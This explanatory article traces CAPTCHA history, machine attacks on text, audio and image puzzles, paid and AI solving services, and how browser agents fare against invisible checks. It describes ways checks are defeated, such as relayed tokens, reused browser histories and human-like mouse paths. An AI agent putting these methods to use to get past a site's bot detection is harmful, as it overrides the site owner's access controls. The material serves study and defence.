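# CAPTCHAs and bot detection as a barrier to AI agents on the web

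## What is a CAPTCHA, and what is bot detection meant to stop?

A CAPTCHA is an automated test that a website uses to tell people from programs. The name stands for Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining CAPTCHA*). Most people have seen one as a puzzle, such as a distorted word to type or a grid of photographs with traffic lights to click. CAPTCHAs are one form of bot detection. A bot is a program that visits websites automatically, and a site may also look for bots without setting a puzzle, by checking signs such as the visitor's browser software, network address or mouse movements.

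The search engine AltaVista ran an early test of this kind in 1997. It let anyone submit a web address for indexing, and it asked submitters to read slightly distorted characters to keep out programs that submitted addresses automatically. Luis von Ahn, Manuel Blum, Nicholas Hopper and John Langford coined the name CAPTCHA in 2000. In 2003, von Ahn, Blum and colleagues formally defined the idea in *CAPTCHA*.

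For most of the history of CAPTCHAs, the bots that encountered them were scripts, which repeat a fixed routine and break when a page changes. These bots now also include browser agents, AI systems that read web pages and click, type and drag in a browser to carry out a task described in ordinary language.

### The abuses, and why volume matters

In November 1999 the technology site Slashdot ran an online poll on the best graduate school in computer science. The site recorded voters' network addresses to stop anyone voting twice, but students at Carnegie Mellon found a way round this and wrote a program that voted for their university thousands of times. The next day students at MIT wrote their own. According to von Ahn and colleagues, MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while every other school had fewer than 1,000. Their paper also describes bots that signed up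 for thousands of free email accounts every minute, and programs that guessed passwords by running through long lists of candidates.

The list has since grown. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, has 21 entries in its catalogue *Category:Automated Threat*. They include scraping (copying a site's content in bulk), scalping (buying up scarce goods such as tickets) and credential stuffing (trying names and passwords stolen from one site at the login pages of others). Two definitions in *Bots, Fraud, and the OWASP Automated Threats Project (Overview)*, a summary by the network-security company F5, show how much these abuses depend on repetition. "Account creation" means making multiple accounts for later misuse, and "carding" means making many payment attempts to find out which numbers in a bulk lot of stolen cards still work.

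OWASP excludes from this family attacks in which a tool exploits a single software flaw. The remaining attacks mostly consist of ordinary actions on a site, such as signing up, logging in, paying or reading, that software repeats too many times. A single request may therefore look harmless.

An example with invented numbers shows why volume matters. Suppose that one stolen password in a thousand still works at another site. An attacker who tries them by hand, at a minute each, spends nearly 17 hours on every account he breaks into, whereas a program can try all thousand in a few minutes. If a defence adds a tenth of a cent to the cost of each attempt, each stolen account costs the attacker a dollar more, which may or may not be more than he can sell it for. Rijo describes the premise of the CAPTCHA in these economic terms: the site sets a task that is cheap for a person and expensive for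 software. Such a defence can let some bots through and still work, as long as it makes the attack unprofitable.

Abuse doesn't always require volume, since a thief who already has a working password needs only one login. A browser agent that books a single restaurant table for its owner is also automation, and although bookings on that scale wouldn't trouble a restaurant, the agent faces the same checks as a bot that books every table in town.

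Estimates of how much automation websites face vary with who is counting and what they count. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare tracked 230 billion daily threats and here is what it found* reports that bots make 94% of all login attempts on the network of Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for other websites. *Broken Gates*, a study from Florida International University by Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026), cites a 2025 report by the telecommunications company Verizon that put credential stuffing at 19% of daily login attempts in a set of single sign-on logs. The two figures could both be right, since Cloudflare's covers bots of every kind and Verizon's covers one type of attack on one type of login system.

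Thales' *Bad Bot Report* (2026) puts bots at 53% of all web traffic and harmful bots at 40%. Cloudflare's public tracker showed bots making 57.6% of requests in June 2026, according to IBM's *The web's top user?*, which warns that the figure may not mean what it seems to. Thales and Cloudflare both sell protection against bots. A share of requests is also a poor measure of harm, because one harmless search-engine crawler can fetch thousands of pages in the time a person reads one.

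### The 2003 definition

Nobody can prove that a program will never pass a test that people pass. Von Ahn and colleagues point out that, on a mechanistic view, the human brain is itself a program that passes it. They therefore borrowed a method from cryptography. Cryptographers cannot prove that factoring very large numbers is hard, so they assume it is and show that anyone who broke their cipher could also factor such numbers. The 2003 definition of a CAPTCHA uses an unsolved problem in artificial intelligence instead of factoring.

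One requirement in the definition is that the test be (α, β)-human executable, meaning that at least a fraction α of the population passes it with probability greater than β. If α = 0.95 and β = 0.9, at least 95 people in 100 would each have a more than 90% chance of passing. Only testing people can establish whether a test meets this requirement, and the authors note that the result may vary with people's native language or with a disability such as colour blindness.

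The other part of the definition concerns programs. An AI problem here consists of a set of instances, a probability distribution over them and a function that gives the right answers. Some fraction of people must be able to solve it. The problem is (δ, τ)-hard if no current program answers correctly with probability at least δ within time τ, and AI researchers agree that such a program is hard to find.

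An **(α, β, η)-CAPTCHA** is then an (α, β)-human executable test paired with a (δ, τ)-hard AI problem. Any program that passes the test with probability greater than η can be turned, by a known method, into a solution to that problem, so a program with a success rate above η must have achieved something new in AI. A useful test has β close to 1 and η close to 0.

Repeating the test can widen a small gap between β and η. If the best program passes one round with probability 0.10, it passes two in a row with probability 0.01. But a person who passes nine rounds in ten passes two in a row only 81% of the time, so a site can set m rounds and admit anyone who passes more than k of them. The number of rounds needed to bring both error rates, for people and for programs, down to ε grows no faster than ln(1/ε)/(β − η)². Because the gap is squared, shrinking it from 0.8 to 0.2 raises this bound sixteenfold,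 and people have to sit through the extra rounds. Once programs pass as often as people do, repetition can't separate them.

The definition also requires a CAPTCHA to work even if an attacker knows everything about it except the random choices it makes each time. The paper's example of a test that fails this requirement shows either a paragraph from a secret book or one generated by a computer, and asks whether it makes sense. In 2003 that test might well have separated people from machines, but it does not count as a CAPTCHA because anyone who got hold of the book could pass it without any advance in AI.

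The paper therefore calls CAPTCHAs a win-win situation. Either a CAPTCHA holds and sites can tell people from programs, or someone breaks it and solves a useful AI problem. The paper contrasts this with factoring, where a faster method would mainly help code-breakers. A program that could recognise distorted images and sounds would, for example, help copyright owners find altered copies of their songs and pictures on the web. Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik had already written a program that passed Yahoo's distorted-word test about 80% of the time, and they regarded it as significant progress in text recognition generally.

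The argument has limits, some of which the authors state themselves. Yahoo's test came with no proof that a program able to pass it could read text under other distortions, so a break might have exploited a quirk of that one test. The benefits also go to different people, since researchers gain a method when a CAPTCHA is broken, but the site loses its protection. The authors did not expect any single test to last, and wrote that many AI researchers believed all hard AI problems would eventually be solved. Their solution was for a site to switch to a new problem when the old one is solved. Visitors must respond within a short time, so a program written later cannot undo checks already made. This approach works only as long as there are new problems to switch to, and machines went on to solve the text, audio and image puzzles in turn.

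A larger gap is that the definition covers only attacks by a program working alone. A program that forwards each puzzle to a paid worker and enters the worker's answer will pass at the human rate without solving any AI problem. The win-win argument leaves out this outcome, in which the site loses its protection and researchers learn nothing.

### From page load to verdict

The exchange behind a CAPTCHA is much the same whatever the test. Google Cloud documents the sequence for a login page that uses reCAPTCHA, Google's CAPTCHA service. The visitor's browser loads the page along with a script from Google, which begins to collect signals. When the visitor tries to log in, the script requests a verdict, and Google returns an encrypted, short-lived code called a token to the browser. The browser sends the token to the site's server, which sends it to Google for assessment. Google replies with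 a risk score between 0.0 and 1.0 and a set of reason codes, and the site decides whether to allow the login. If the service sets a puzzle, the visitor solves it before the browser receives the token.

A score near 1.0 means the visitor is probably a person, and most sites set their threshold at 0.5, according to Rijo. The provider assigns the score, but each site chooses its own threshold, so one site may admit a visitor who scores 0.6 while a stricter one turns the same visitor away.

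Turnstile, Cloudflare's rival service, works in a similar way. Its tokens last five minutes and can be used once, and Cloudflare's *Validate the token* tells site owners never to rely on the check in the visitor's browser alone. The visitor could alter what the browser reports, but not what the site's server and the provider send each other. Google's tokens expire after two minutes. Google's *Verifying the user's response* says each can be verified only once, to prevent an attacker from replaying an old token. A token shows that some visitor passed a check, but not that the same visitor is now filling in the form. Solving services, which sell solved CAPTCHAs for a fee, exploit this limitation.

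### Puzzles and invisible checks

A puzzle gives the visitor a visible task and grades the answer, while an invisible check relies on background signals, usually without the visitor having to do anything. Cloudflare's Turnstile, for example, runs a series of small tests inside the browser. Cloudflare says these include computations that take the machine some effort and probes for the quirks of particular browsers. In managed mode, a visitor who seems suspicious may have to tick a box, but there are "no images or text to decipher", according to Cloudflare's *Turnstile widgets*.

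Google's reCAPTCHA products include both CAPTCHAs and background bot detection. Version 2 assesses the visitor in the background and shows a grid of images if the result is inconclusive. Version 3 never shows a puzzle and only returns a score.

Invisible checks now appear to be the more common kind. Ousat and colleagues examined 350,174 landing pages of the web's most-visited sites and found code from at least one of four major services on 35,786 of them. Version 3 of reCAPTCHA accounted for 67% of these, version 2 for 25%, Turnstile for 5% and hCaptcha, a service that sets image puzzles, for 3%. The number of protected sites must be higher, because CAPTCHAs usually sit on sign-up, login and checkout pages, which the survey did not visit. It may therefore have missed more puzzles than background scripts, which can run on any page.

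Websites have moved away from puzzles in large part because puzzles drive customers away. In April 2026, Google folded reCAPTCHA into a broader product called Fraud Defense. In *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA*, Zhen (2026) promised most users "silent background verification" instead of puzzles. The new product is also meant to judge AI agents, along with people and older kinds of bot.

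An invisible check doesn't meet the 2003 definition of a CAPTCHA, although the industry still sells it under that name. It doesn't require solving an AI problem, so a program can get past it without advancing AI, perhaps just by presenting the right kind of browser.

### The three layers of a browser agent

That possibility matters for AI agents because an agent includes more than a language model. Ousat and colleagues divide a browser agent into three layers. The language model receives the page as text, a screenshot or both, and selects the next action. A control mechanism turns that action into clicks, keystrokes and drags. The bottom layer is the environment, which consists of the browser with its cookies and history, the account signed in to it, and its network address.

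An agent can fail a check at any of these layers. Puzzles mainly test the model. Some agents in the study found the puzzle and started on it but could not solve it. A model can also recognise the right object but give a position too far off for the puzzle to accept.

How an agent controls its browser can reveal that it is software, even when every answer is correct. For example, it may drag a slider to the right spot along a path that no human hand would take. A process check looks for this by testing how a visitor produced an answer. In the study, Turnstile was also sensitive to how an agent controlled its browser.

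When bot detection checks an agent's environment, the model's intelligence may hardly matter. Version 3 of reCAPTCHA blocked agents that were capable of filling in the login form. The same agents got in, with no change to their models, when the researchers ran them in a browser with a long-used account and its accumulated history.

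## How did machines learn to solve text, audio and image puzzles?

From AltaVista's 1997 test until about 2014, most CAPTCHAs were pictures of distorted text. *Building Segmentation Based Human-Friendly Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)*, by Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues at Microsoft (2005), explains why designers preferred text. People learn to read as children and need few instructions, and every character has its own key. Eight keystrokes allow more than a trillion answers, too many to guess, and a desktop computer of the time could generate over 300 such puzzles a second. Software could already read printed pages, but it failed on letters that a designer had bent, tilted and crossed with lines.

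### The first attacks on distorted words

Yahoo's puzzle, EZ-Gimpy, showed a single word on a cluttered background, and it was weak partly because the word always came from the same list of 561. *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter* (2003), by Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik, describes a program that beat it. The program traced the edges in the picture. At sample points along those edges, it recorded the distance and direction of the other edges, then compared these records with ones made from clean letters. One version looked for letters first and kept only strings that formed a word on the list. It found the right word in 158 of 191 images, or 83%. A second version matched whole words and found 176, or 92%. A year later, *Distortion Estimation Techniques in Solving Visual CAPTCHAs*, by Moy and colleagues, reported success rates of 99% on EZ-Gimpy and 78% on a puzzle made of four distorted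 letters.

Gimpy, the harder puzzle on which Yahoo's was based, showed overlapping pairs of words, and the visitor had to type any three of the words. A single letter cut out of the image was often illegible even to a person. Mori and Malik tried the whole-word program on 24 images, and it passed on a third of them. They concluded that Gimpy still could not keep bots out, because a program that fails two times in three can send thousands of requests.

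In *Using Machine Learning to Break Visual Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)*, Chellapilla and Simard considered a puzzle safe if a program could solve it no more than once in 10,000 attempts. They based this limit on the cost of an automated attempt compared with that of paying a person. EZ-Gimpy did not meet it, because a program that typed a random word from the puzzle's list, without any image recognition, would have been right once in 561 tries, about 18 times the limit.

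### Why touching letters were the hard part

Kumar Chellapilla and Patrice Simard, also at Microsoft, attacked six CAPTCHAs in 2004, and they did it in two steps. The first step, segmentation, finds the letters and cuts the picture into pieces that hold one letter each. In the second step, recognition, a neural network (a program that learns from labelled examples) identifies the letter in each piece. The attack succeeds only if the cuts are right and the network then gets every letter right, so its success rate is

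P = s × rⁿ

where s is the share of pictures that the program cuts correctly, r is the share of single letters that the network recognises, and n is the number of letters.

| CAPTCHA | Pictures cut correctly (s) | Letters recognised (r) | Average length (n) | Puzzles solved (P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailblocks | 88.8% | 95.9% | 7 | 66.2% |
| Register.com | 95.4% | 87.1% | 5 | 47.8% |
| Yahoo, second version | 58.4% | 95.2% | 5 | 45.7% |
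| Yahoo, first version (EZ-Gimpy) | 56.2% | 90.3% | 4.8 | 34.4% |
| Ticketmaster | 16.6% | 82.3% | 6.23 | 4.9% |
| Google | 10.2% | 89.3% | 6.5 | 4.9% |

The network recognized letters well on every site, and the differences between sites came mostly from segmentation. Google's puzzle had no background clutter, but its letters stood so close together that they often touched. If the letters had been separated perfectly, the same network would have solved about 48% of Google's puzzles instead of 4.9%. Perfect recognition without better segmentation would have raised the rate to only 10.2%. Even 4.9% was nearly 500 times the limit that Chellapilla and Simard had set.

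Separating letters is harder than recognising them because the program must also reject shapes that aren't letters. A recogniser given one clean letter chooses among a few dozen answers. A program that doesn't know where the letters are must try many positions, and most of them contain half a letter, the join between two letters or a stray line. An "r" that touches an "n" looks like an "m". There are too many of these meaningless shapes to collect examples of them all, so the network mistakes some for letters, and each mistake adds to the number of possible combinations. If it marks 20 possible letters in a picture that contains eight, there are 125,970 ways to choose the eight.

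To make puzzles harder for software, Chellapilla and Simard drew one with extra arcs that a program could easily mistake for parts of letters. Microsoft used a similar version for Hotmail registrations. In a 2005 study by Chellapilla and colleagues, people still read about nine in ten characters on puzzles of this type. The researchers also warned that fewer puzzles would remain easy for people and hard for software, because software would improve and people would not. Other sites squeezed their letters together until they overlapped, a technique known as collapsing. *A Low-cost Attack on a Microsoft CAPTCHA*, published by Jeff Yan and Ahmad Salah El Ahmad in 2008, described new ways to separate the characters in Microsoft's puzzle.

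In the widest test of these defences, Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell (2011) of Stanford ran one program against the CAPTCHAs of 15 popular websites, as reported in *Text-based CAPTCHA Strengths and Weaknesses*. They considered the limit of one success in 10,000 attempts too ambitious and counted a CAPTCHA as broken if the program solved it at least 1% of the time. The program broke 13 of the 15, with success rates from 2% on the social network Skyrock to 93% on the file-sharing site Megaupload.

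How well collapsing worked depended on the rest of the design. The program couldn't detect where eBay's touching digits met, but eBay always used six digits of roughly equal width, so the program could estimate where to cut and solved 43% of the puzzles. Google and reCAPTCHA varied both the number and the width of their characters, and the program solved none of their puzzles.

### Cutting and reading in one step

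In the two-step method, the program has to cut the picture into letters before it can recognise them, but it would cut more accurately if it already knew what the letters were. The next generation of attacks cut and recognised the letters at the same time.

Google built one of the puzzle-solving networks for another purpose, to read house numbers in Street View, its collection of street-level photographs, and so place buildings on maps more accurately. *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues, 2013) describes the network, which takes in the whole picture and estimates how many characters it contains and what stands in each position, without being told where to separate them. Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that the early layers learned to find and separate the digits and the later ones recognized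 them. The network correctly read 96% of the house numbers in a public test collection.

They then trained a similar network on millions of images from reCAPTCHA. It correctly transcribed 99.8% of a test set of 100,000 images from the hardest category. Two years earlier, the Stanford program had failed to solve any reCAPTCHA images.

This was roughly the win-win that von Ahn and colleagues had described, since the system had by then transcribed close to 100 million house numbers. Goodfellow and colleagues added that reCAPTCHA as a whole was no weaker, because it already judged visitors by other signals as well as their answers. Google had an obvious interest in making this claim, but the claim was consistent with the version of reCAPTCHA it introduced in December 2014, in which visitors who seemed low-risk only had to tick a box.

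Few attackers had millions of labelled images, but in *The End is Nigh* (2014), Bursztein, Aigrain and colleagues at Google and Stanford described a program that needed fewer than 1,000 per puzzle type. It listed many ways to cut up an image, scored how much each piece resembled a known letter, and looked for the combination with the best scores. It solved 5% of Yahoo's puzzles, about 22% of reCAPTCHA's and 55% of those of the Chinese search engine Baidu. A rival program written specifically for the 2011 version of reCAPTCHA did better on that version, solving 40%, but it solved none of CNN's puzzles, while the general program solved 51% of them. The web page of the 2011 Stanford paper now carries a warning that such general techniques have made its attacks and its advice to designers obsolete.

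The AI company Vicarious tried to reduce the need for examples much further. In 2013 it announced a program that recognised up to 90% of the characters in modern CAPTCHAs, which would mean solving about 43% of eight-letter puzzles if its errors were independent. Von Ahn was unimpressed and said he saw such announcements every few months. Four years later Vicarious published its method in *Science*. *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency* describes a system that models how letter shapes, including partly hidden ones, produce a picture, and treats separating and recognising letters as a single problem. On a benchmark of text in natural scenes, the system outperformed deep neural networks while using one three-hundredth as much training data.

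By then the practical stakes were smaller. Google shut down the original text version of reCAPTCHA in March 2018.

### The audio version

Blind visitors cannot solve a visual puzzle, so many sites also offer a recording of spoken characters or words, with noise added to confuse software. Any visitor can choose the audio version, so an attacker only has to solve the easier of the two.

Researchers first attacked the recordings much as they had attacked the pictures, by cutting them into separate sounds and training a classifier on the pieces. According to *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer, 2024), a group that included von Ahn solved up to 71% of audio puzzles this way in 2008. Ordinary speech recognition did not work at that stage. On eBay's audio puzzle, one of the best speech recognisers available was right at most 1% of the time, while a classifier trained on the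 puzzle itself was right more than 75% of the time, according to a 2011 paper by Bursztein and colleagues.

In May 2012 three members of the hacker group DC949 announced that they could solve reCAPTCHA's recordings 99.1% of the time, again with machine learning. Google replaced the puzzle hours before their talk. The new recordings lasted 30 seconds instead of eight and were much harder for both people and programs to understand. The group adapted its program and solved about 60% of the new recordings.

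Speech recognition improved in the meantime, mostly for uses unrelated to CAPTCHAs, such as dictation and transcription. By 2018 a freely available program was sending reCAPTCHA's recordings to general speech-to-text services and entering the text they returned, so its author did not have to train a speech model on the puzzle. Plesner and colleagues list the program but could not get its code to run, so they give no success rate for it. They report that reCAPTCHA limits how many audio puzzles a visitor can solve, which presumably also restricts the people Google provides the recordings for.

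### Answers that became labels

Von Ahn had come to regret that his invention made people spend millions of hours typing words nobody needed. In 2007, he and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon launched reCAPTCHA to put that time to use. Google bought it in 2009.

reCAPTCHA helped to digitise old books and newspapers. Two text-recognition programs read each scanned page, and if they disagreed on a word, or the word wasn't in the dictionary, it became part of a CAPTCHA. Because reCAPTCHA didn't know the right answer for these words, it showed each one alongside a word that it had already identified. The visitor passed or failed on the known word, and a visitor who got it right was probably right about the other one too.

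The service then counted votes, giving half a point to each program's reading and one point to each person's answer. It accepted a reading that reached 2.5 points, so "fife" was accepted if one program and two people read the word that way. It discarded a word as unreadable if six people gave up on it. By 2010 reCAPTCHA was showing more than 100 million puzzles a day, and the answers helped to digitise the archives of *The New York Times* and, later, books for Google Books.

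In 2012 Google added photographs from Street View, and visitors began labeling images as well as text. Many people suspect that the answers train self-driving cars, because so many of the later puzzles show traffic lights, buses and crossings. Plesner and colleagues also mention this suspicion. Google denied it in 2021, saying it used the data only to improve Google Maps.

Goodfellow and colleagues credit the labelling for their house-number network to a team of operators in India, so the network is weak evidence that visitors who solved CAPTCHAs trained the machines that later beat them. Still, using CAPTCHAs to collect labels conflicted with using them to keep bots out. Answers were most useful where software failed, and each one was another example that software could learn from.

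### Choosing photographs

Image puzzles seemed a natural successor to text puzzles, since a bus can appear in far more shapes, colours and positions than a letter can. An early one, Microsoft's Asirra, had visitors sort pictures of cats from dogs. Less than a year after Asirra's release, a program broke it by learning to tell the images' textures apart, according to *The End is Nigh*.

Version 2 of reCAPTCHA, released in 2014, came to use three kinds of image puzzle. The first shows a grid of nine pictures, and the visitor picks every one that contains a given object, such as stairs. The second divides a single photograph into 16 squares, and the visitor picks those that contain part of an object, such as a motorcycle. The third works like the first, except that a new picture replaces each one the visitor clicks.

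In 2016 Suphannee Sivakorn, Jason Polakis and Angelos Keromytis built a program that solved 70.8% of these image puzzles, at 19.2 seconds each, according to *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a study of how people use reCAPTCHA. The background check that decided who had to solve a puzzle was weaker than the puzzles themselves. It relied mainly on tracking cookies, small files that let Google recognise a returning browser. *Dazed & Confused* reports that a program could create at least 63,000 valid cookies a day from one network address and use them to pass more than 50,000 tick-box checks a day without solving any image puzzle.

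Object detection, the branch of computer vision that finds and names things in photographs, then raised the success rate on image puzzles. In *An Object Detection based Solver for Google's Image reCAPTCHA v2* (2021), Hossen, Tu and colleagues tested a program on four websites. It passed 656 of 788 challenges (83%), taking about 20 seconds on each. It did worse on challenges that replace pictures after a click, passing 71% in about 44 seconds each.

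In 2024 Andreas Plesner, Tobias Vontobel and Roger Wattenhofer of ETH Zurich reported a 100% success rate in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*. They compared it with the 68% to 71% of earlier work but left out the 83%. The earlier rates measured the share of challenges a program passed, while the ETH team counted a run as a success if reCAPTCHA eventually let the program through, however many puzzles that took.

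The image classifier labelled 82.4% of single pictures correctly, and reCAPTCHA responded to a mistake by showing another puzzle instead of refusing access. In the basic set-up, the program got through in all 100 runs but needed an average of 19.2 puzzles per run, and 91 in the worst case. That result depended on using a new network address for every run. When all the runs came from one address, the program got through about 20 of them, and then reCAPTCHA kept showing puzzles until the researchers gave up after around 200.

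The rest of the improvement came from changes outside the image classifier, which stayed the same. The first version of the program clicked on pictures without moving the mouse pointer. Moving the pointer cut the average number of puzzles from 19.2 to between eight and ten. The researchers then gave the program the cookies and history of a real person's browser, signed in to a Google account. This lowered the average from 8.4 to 2.7 and the worst case from 58 to eight.

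A person working under the same conditions needed 3.5 puzzles on average, and the difference from the program's 2.7 was not statistically significant. The comparison is rough because it rests on one person, who mostly received the slow kind of puzzle with replacement pictures, while the program mostly received the other two kinds. All the tests ran on Google's demonstration page, where there was nothing to protect. But the study shows that reCAPTCHA's image puzzles could no longer distinguish this program from a person, and that the browser strongly affected how many puzzles either of them faced.

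### Retraining and replacement

Almost all these attacks depended on examples of the particular puzzle they were meant to solve. Chellapilla and Simard labelled 2,500 images by hand for each experiment and wrote separate cutting rules for each site. Even the general program of 2014, which needed no new code, had to learn each site's characters afresh. *Using Synthetic Data to Train Neural Networks is Model-Based Reasoning* (2017) replaced hand-labelled examples with generated images, but it trained a separate network for each style of CAPTCHA, and the networks proved brittle. Dileep George, a co-founder of Vicarious, said in WGBH's *AI model fundamentally cracks CAPTCHAs, scientists say* (2017) that earlier attacks exploited the weaknesses of one kind of CAPTCHA and that slight changes could stop them.

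A provider could therefore recover by changing the puzzle. According to The Register's *Popular CAPTCHAs easily defeated* (2011), the Stanford team advised designers to keep alternatives ready, and the news site Digg switched to reCAPTCHA after its own CAPTCHA failed the team's test. Image puzzles allowed smaller changes, such as asking for a different kind of object. For the puzzles with 16 squares, Plesner and colleagues used a ready-made model that could recognize only nine of the 13 kinds of object that reCAPTCHA asked for, so their program had to skip any puzzle that asked for one of the other four.

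New puzzles were not always harder for programs to solve. In 2004, Yahoo replaced its word list with random letters and digits, which stopped programs from guessing words from a dictionary. But the new images were easier to split into characters and read, and Chellapilla and Simard's program, which had never used the dictionary, solved 46% of the new puzzles, compared with 34% of the old ones. When Baidu switched to hollow letters, the 2014 program's success rate rose from 39% to 55%. The stronger distortions that reCAPTCHA introduced in 2013 made almost no difference to that program's success rate.

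Retraining was also getting easier. By 2011, Bursztein and colleagues could train their classifier on 500 examples in 20 seconds, and 100 examples were enough to show whether it could break a puzzle. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, labeled the examples. The provider had to find a new puzzle that millions of people could solve without instructions. How long each new puzzle stopped attackers depended on how quickly they could collect examples and retrain. Later general AI models could often skip that step.

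## Why can paid human solvers defeat any puzzle?

Every CAPTCHA has to let people through, and a site cannot tell whether its visitor solved the puzzle or paid someone in another country to solve it. A hired worker also needs no examples or retraining to solve a new kind of puzzle.

Harder puzzles don't stop paid solvers, because a puzzle too hard for them would usually be too hard for the site's customers too. Making puzzles harder only raises the price of an answer. *Re: CAPTCHAs* (Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues, 2010) therefore treated the CAPTCHA as an economic barrier.

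Some attackers got CAPTCHAs solved for free. Koobface, a network of infected computers, showed the computers' owners CAPTCHAs to solve, disguised as a Microsoft system task. Motoyama and colleagues thought such tricks were too conspicuous to matter much, so they studied paid work instead. The earliest advertisement they found for a full-time solver dates from 2006 and drew bids of about $10 per 1,000 puzzles.

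### How a service relays a puzzle

With distorted text, a solving service only has to return the letters. Motoyama and colleagues describe a case in which a program for registering Gmail accounts in bulk sent the picture of a Google CAPTCHA to a service called DeCaptcher, which charged $2 per 1,000 CAPTCHAs. DeCaptcher passed it to an affiliated site, PixProfit, which paid a worker $1 per 1,000 to type the letters. The answer went back the same way, and the program entered it in Gmail's form.

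Image puzzles need clicks, and a new picture may appear after each one. *How Secure is Your Website?* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes how solving services adapted to this. The customer tells the service which page and CAPTCHA it faces, and the service loads and solves the CAPTCHA in the customer's place. The CAPTCHA provider issues a token to the service, which hands it to the customer to submit with the form. The token passes verification because it is genuine, fresh and unused.

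### Prices and pay in 2010

Motoyama and colleagues hired eight solving services and sent them a puzzle every five minutes for up to 133 days, using puzzles from popular websites and reCAPTCHA. They treated the services' most common answer as correct. This rule failed on about 8% of the 1,025 puzzles they checked by hand.

Human solving services charged $1 to $20 per 1,000 puzzles. The median answer took 14 seconds, and three-quarters arrived within 20 seconds. At seven of the eight services, 86% to 89% of the answers were correct. A program written specifically for reCAPTCHA solved 30% of reCAPTCHA puzzles from early 2008 and 18% of those from late 2009.

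Workers could also learn a new kind of puzzle without anyone writing code. When the researchers made their own version of Asirra, the cat-and-dog puzzle, workers at the most expensive service solved it 40% of the time and improved over 12 days. DeCaptcher began selling solutions to the real Asirra five weeks after Microsoft put it on one of its sites. DeCaptcher charged double its usual price, and 47% of its answers were correct.

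The researchers also signed up as workers. To avoid helping attackers, they solved nothing themselves and sent each puzzle back to the same service as paying customers. The two worker sites they joined paid $0.50 to $1 per 1,000 puzzles, or 15 to 30 cents an hour at 12 seconds a puzzle. Advertised wages had reached $10 per 1,000 in 2007, then fell as recruiters turned from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam. One site, Kolotibablo, listed the earnings of its top 100 workers, who averaged $106 a month in December 2009 and $47 a month later, after it cut their bonuses. According to Krebs on Security (2012), the site's guide said workers could make more money by recruiting others.

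To find out where the workers lived, the researchers sent them puzzles whose answer was the current time. Of the 1,583 usable replies, 78% matched the time zone that includes China. Other puzzles spelled out digits in 21 languages. At five of the six services still in business, workers got 38% to 62% of the English ones right, well below their accuracy on ordinary CAPTCHAs.

That result points to an exception to the rule that workers can solve any puzzle that customers can. A puzzle based on language or local knowledge might stop workers abroad while admitting a site's own customers. The solving service Antigate used such a test, asking new customers to type the name of Russia's prime minister in Cyrillic, apparently to keep Westerners out. Motoyama and colleagues knew of no general way to produce many such questions without turning away too many legitimate visitors.

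### From workers to software

In 2010, hiring people to solve puzzles was still a better investment than writing software to do it. The owner of one solving service told Motoyama and colleagues that he had tried software and called it "a big waste of time". The researchers assumed that a program able to solve 30% of a new puzzle type would cost $10,000 to write. With workers paid $0.50 per 1,000 puzzles, the program would have to solve 20 million, in more than 65 million attempts, before it became cheaper. A site would probably notice long before then, because a sudden fall in the share of correct answers suggests that software is answering, and the site could then change its puzzle.

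As image recognition became cheaper and more accurate, solving services relied more on software. In 2022, Gao, Xu and colleagues reported in *Demystifying the Underground Ecosystem of Account Registration Bots* that services used machine learning for most simple text puzzles and sent harder ones to people. A year later, Jin and colleagues ordered solutions from five services, once every five minutes for a day. Four advertised human workers, while the fifth, CapSolver, advertised only AI. The researchers concluded from CapSolver's prices and response times that its claim was true. It charged the least for every type of puzzle and solved most types more than 80% of the time.

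Most of these tests ran on demonstration pages owned by 2Captcha, one of the five services, and a site under attack may be harder to get into. On the sign-up page for Microsoft's Outlook, three of the services, including CapSolver, reported for every request that the puzzle was unsolvable. That page used FunCaptcha, a set of logical and spatial reasoning puzzles from the security company Arkose Labs.

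Software was reaching Microsoft's sign-up pages by other routes. In December 2023, Microsoft obtained a court order to seize websites from a group it calls Storm-1152. Microsoft's *Disrupting the gateway services to cybercrime* (2023) names three sites that sold CAPTCHA solving, and American Banker's *Court orders shutdown of websites said to target Microsoft, aid hackers* describes their services as AI-based. Other sellers supply the software itself. Arkose Labs' *Newly Discovered Group Offers CAPTCHA-Solving Services to Cybercriminals* describes a group whose packages start at $70 and estimates its 2023 revenue at $1.7 million or more.

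Nobody has a reliable figure for the size of the whole trade. Gao and colleagues estimate that the market for everything needed to register fake accounts, including phone numbers that receive verification codes and borrowed network addresses, is worth $4.8 million to $128.1 million a year. Ousat and colleagues quote that range as an estimate of the market for solving services, which are only one part of it. Gao and colleagues multiplied the cost of one account by an estimated 775,000 new accounts a day. The CAPTCHA part of that cost ran from 0.15 cents to 30 cents, so by the same arithmetic solving alone would bring in between $0.4 million and $85 million a year. The range is wide because prices vary widely, and the estimate leaves out solving for any purpose other than registration.

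### Seven services against current defences

Ousat and colleagues tested solving services against current CAPTCHAs and invisible checks. They built seven login pages, each with a different defence, and kept them online for more than eight months before the final tests so that the providers of those defences would not be judging visitors to brand-new sites. They then bought tokens from seven solving services that charge between $0.10 and $5.00 per 1,000.

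In each trial, a program opened a login page, ordered a token from a solving service and waited up to four minutes for it. The program then had the CAPTCHA provider verify the token instead of relying on the service's claim of success. For reCAPTCHA version 3, a token had to score above 0.5. Each service completed 100 trials against every defence it supported.

| Defence | Services offering it | Success rate | Median time |
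|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA v2, tick-box | 7 of 7 | 100% | 49 seconds |
| reCAPTCHA v2, invisible | 7 of 7 | 100% | 53 seconds |
| Turnstile, managed | 6 of 7 | 100% | 14 seconds |
| Turnstile, invisible | 6 of 7 | 100% | 17 seconds |
| hCaptcha, easy | 2 of 7 | 100% | 55 seconds |
| hCaptcha, hard | 2 of 7 | 58–100% | 93 seconds |
| reCAPTCHA v3 | 7 of 7 | 0–63% (average 23%) | 18 seconds |

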